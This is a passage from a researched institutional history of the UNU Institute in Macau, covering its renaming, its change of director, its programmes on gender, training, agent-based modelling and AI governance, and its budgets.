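By the time Best left in late 2018, the institute was already using the name "UNU Institute in Macau". UNU doesn't seem to have announced or explained the change, so the best way to date it is to compare documents from around that time.

The new name may first appear in UNU Macau's *UNU Institute in Macau Signs a MOU with City University of Macau* (2018), a news item that uses it throughout. The item covers a data science agreement signed on 28 May 2018, with Best in attendance. But it is undated, and UNU could have changed the wording later. Best's farewell interview shows that the new name can appear in accounts of earlier years. In the interview, as published by UNU Macau, he uses it for the institute he joined in 2015, which was then called UNU-CS.

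The relocation notice of 5 November 2018 is firmer evidence because it is dated. UNU Macau used the new name in it, on a website whose address still contained the letters "cs". UNU Macau's *Rector of University of Macau Joins UNU Institute in Macau Advisory Board* (31 January 2019) also uses the name. Tim Unwin places the change around the handover from Best to his successor, Jingbo Huang, and these dates broadly support him. The name was in use while UNU was still searching for a successor, so it probably wasn't Huang's idea.

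UIA's international yearbook of organisations still lists the institute under its earlier name, *United Nations University Institute on Computing and Society (UNU-CS)*.

### The formal name

A UNU institute's everyday name can differ from its formal one. When UNU-FLORES in Dresden became UNU Resource Nexus, UNU called the new name a "short form", distinct from the institute's formal name.

According to UNU's *Report of the Council of the United Nations University* (2025), each institute's statute and its agreement with the host country set out its mandate. The Council adopts the statutes. UNU's *Statute of the United Nations University Operating Unit on Policy-Driven Electronic Governance* (2014), for example, covers the legal status of the Guimarães unit and how to amend the text. A similar statute for Macau would probably show the institute's legal name and whether the Council ever adopted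 the name UNU-CS. That statute, the host agreement and any Council decision on the renaming do not seem to be publicly available.

The limited evidence points towards the software-technology name of 1992. The president of the Macao Foundation, which has a formal role in the institute, used "UNU-IIST" throughout his 2023 message in the anniversary book by Jesus. UNU Macau's *The United Nations University International Institute for Software Technology Hosts Delegation* (2026), about a visit from the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Macau, uses the old name in full in its headline but mostly "UNU Institute in Macau" in the text. UNU Macau's homepage still had both names in late 2026.

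The simplest explanation is that the agreement with the host still contains the original name. But UNU said in January 2015 that the new institute "supersedes" UNU-IIST, which suggests more than a change of name. The Council may have formally adopted UNU-CS and later dropped it, or it may never have changed the legal name. Its budget papers don't settle the question, since UNU (2024) and UNU (2025) both use "UNU Institute in Macau" and include neither older name in the list of abbreviations.

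### From Best to Huang

The date of Huang's appointment is unclear. According to her official profile, UNU Macau's *Jingbo Huang*, she has led the institute since 2018. But when Best gave his farewell interview, UNU had only an interim arrangement and had just started an international search, led by a committee of experts. Both accounts could be true if Huang ran the institute during the search and UNU then made her director.

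Best had come from a university laboratory. Huang has spent 25 years in the UN system, including at the UN Secretariat, the UN Development Programme, UNESCO and the UN System Staff College, which trains UN personnel. Her Columbia University doctorate is in communication, computing and technology in education. Training became a larger part of the institute's work under her, as one might expect from her background.

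The institute was still in its borrowed offices at the City University of Macau when Best left. It had returned to Casa Silva Mendes by 2 February 2026, when Huang received the foreign ministry's delegation there, but it may have moved back years earlier.

### Parts of the 2015 agenda that continued

Gender is the clearest case. After the EQUALS research, the institute worked with UN Women from the pandemic onwards. They gave gender-equality advocates in Southeast Asia tools and support against cyberthreats and studied how AI affects women's security. A further project, from May 2025 to June 2026, was to produce a paper on women, peace and cybersecurity in South Asia and a report on Timor-Leste. It combined gender and peace, subjects for which Best had planned separate laboratories.

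The institute also kept studying groups that technology can harm or leave out. Jesus lists a 2021 policy brief on how charities in Hong Kong deal with migrant domestic workers and where technology might help. In an undated description for the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, the institute warned that the growing use of data could "marginalize, exclude and misinform" as well as help countries reach the SDGs. The Small Data Lab of 2015 had started from a similar concern about whose data counted.

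The third part, policy research, now has more clients. According to UNU, the institute advises Macau's government on diversifying its economy and has contributed to work on AI by the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank. UNU lists these contributions without saying what the recipients did with them, so their influence is hard to judge.

The institute also kept its mix of disciplines. By 2023 its researchers came from computer science, psychology, public health, communications and economics. In 2015 UNU aimed to train "computer and social scientists" together, and in later budgets it described a similar aim, writing that the institute "nurtures the next generation of interdisciplinary leaders" in ICT for development.

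### Training and modelling

By about 2022 the institute had launched a training programme on digital technologies for sustainable development, open to people inside and outside the UN. In its budget for 2026 and 2027, UNU planned a separate education unit with three staff, who would run summer and winter schools for students and AI courses for policymakers and diplomats, and contribute to degree programmes at partner universities. UNU also raised the possibility of a double master's degree in AI governance with Tsinghua University in Beijing.

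This is partly a return to the institute's original purpose, but the format is different. Bjørner's fellows stayed for a year or more and worked on a single project with a tutor. The 2026 summer programme lasted four days, according to UNU Macau. A short course can reach more people, but it can't prepare a student to build a railway system or start a computer science department.

Systems modelling is a newer part of the institute's work. Serge Stinckwich, the head of research, told Jesus that researchers shouldn't treat the SDGs one at a time, because progress on one can affect another. An intervention might even be worse than doing nothing. The institute therefore tries to model how people, machines and policies interact, and to involve the people concerned in designing policies.

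One method is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many individuals who follow rules and respond to each other. An invented example shows why this can matter. A government offers shopkeepers a grant to register online, and each of five shopkeepers will register once enough of the others have:

| Shopkeeper | Others needed, town 1 | Others needed, town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
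| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

In town 1, A registers, which leads B to register, then C, and so on until all five have registered. In town 2, A registers and nobody follows, because B and C are each waiting for two others to register first. The average number of others a person waits for is almost the same, 2 in town 1 and 2.2 in town 2, so a forecast based on averages would miss the difference.

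The institute is using this method in its AI Econ Simulator, a project with the UN's commission for Western Asia that runs from June 2025 to March 2028. The project is meant to combine agent-based modelling with large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to simulate the effects of social policies in Arab countries. For instance, a language model could replace a fixed rule like those in the table by predicting how a person in given circumstances would respond to a policy. Its predictions may not match what people in those countries would really do, so the simulator would have to reproduce the known effects of past policies before a government could rely on it for new ones.

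### Artificial intelligence

The institute's AI work grew partly out of its work on gender. Jesus's timeline includes a study of gender-based AI policy in Southeast Asia, done with the ITU in about 2022. The concern is that AI systems learn from data in which some groups are missing or misrepresented. Huang gave Jesus the example of recruitment software that puts people with disabilities at a disadvantage because its training data contain too little about their needs.

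That study came before Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI researcher, became UNU's Rector in March 2023. Under him, AI became a priority for the whole university, and the strategic plan for 2025 to 2029 added "transformative technologies" to peace, development and the environment as a main research theme. His interest in AI was therefore not the only reason the Macau institute took up the subject, but his arrival probably helped the work expand.

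On 25 April 2024 the institute held UNU's first AI conference. Pastorin (2024), in *UNU hosts its first AI conference in Macau*, reported about 500 participants and over 120 speakers. Huang hoped to take the results to the UN's Summit of the Future in New York that September. Participants developed policy guidelines for synthetic data, which a computer generates to stand in for real records.

The second conference, in October 2025, again drew over 500 people, according to *UNU Macau AI Conference 2025 draws over 500 global participants* (Pastorin, 2025). The organisers chose 30 sessions from nearly 300 submissions. The sponsor, the casino and resort company Galaxy Entertainment Group, presented a session on AI and young people. The institute chose AI and education as the theme of the third conference, scheduled for 25 and 26 November 2026.

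The institute launched the UNU Global AI Network at the first conference to bring together universities, companies, governments and civil-society groups. The network started with just over 50 members from 19 countries. By the end of 2025 it had 124 from 36 countries, 72% of them from the Global South, according to UNU's *From Vision to Action*. These figures show that the institute can bring people together on a scale that Best's small staff had little chance to reach, but not whether membership or attendance changed anyone's policy.

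A third kind of partnership is the UNU hub, a university centre that agrees to do research and teaching with a UNU institute. The Macau institute set up its first hub with Lingnan University in Hong Kong in 2025. It launched two more in April 2026 (Pastorin, 2026, *UNU Macau launches 2 hubs in Chinese mainland*). The hub at Tsinghua University deals with ethical and responsible AI, and the hub at East China Normal University in Shanghai deals with AI in finance.

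AI is still only part of the programme. UNU budgeted these amounts for the institute's academic work in 2026 and 2027:

| Programme | US$ thousand |
|---|---|
| AI Econ Simulator | 176 |
| Education and training | 102 |
| Seed money for new research and training | 80 |
| Women, peace and cybersecurity | 62 |
| Digitalisation and human development | 30 |
| AI as a public good | 23 |
| Innovation fund | 20 |
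| **Total** | **493** |

The two projects specifically about AI account for about 40% of the total, and some of the training is about AI too. The second is a study for the Asian Development Bank on how AI could serve as a public good and how this differs from just publishing a system's code. Its budget is small partly because the study was due to end in January 2026. These sums aren't the institute's full spending, since UNU budgets for staff separately.

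In February 2026, Huang told the Chinese delegation that the institute focuses on AI governance and ethics, digital public goods, cybersecurity and resilience, and youth development. UNU Macau's *About* adds gender and technology, digital health and participatory modelling. It also describes the institute as the only one in UNU that focuses on digital technologies and sustainable development. This somewhat overstates the institute's distinctiveness, since UNU-EGOV in Portugal works on technology, governance and development.

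Another UNU institute will soon work in this field. In October 2025 UNU confirmed that it would open an Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Bologna in 2026 to work on responsible AI governance (UNU, 2026). UNU hasn't said how the two institutes will divide the work. The question may become urgent because the UN is reviewing its organisation under the UN80 initiative, partly to reduce duplication.

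### How the institute presents its past

The 2018 farewell interview describes Best as the "inaugural director" of the UNU Institute in Macau and dates the institute's beginning to 2015. Five years after the interview, the institute celebrated its thirtieth anniversary and called Bjørner its founding director. It now gives 1992 as its founding year.

The anniversary book's timeline follows the longer version. Its next entries after the opening of UNU-EGOV in 2014 are the research projects of 2017. It includes EQUALS and Apprise but not UNU-CS, the name under which both began. Marwala's message in the book also goes from the Portuguese unit's founding in 2014 to the present without mentioning the new institute in Macau.

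The book's section on the past consists of interviews with Bjørner and Janowski. There is no interview with Best, though the institute's team pays tribute in the introduction to "each and every other director". Hannah Thinyane's work on migrant workers, which started under Best, appears in the section "Tales from the Future". The team also writes that "This is not a history book", and it is not a complete record. Readers who know the institute only from this book could miss that a new institute started work under Best in 2015.
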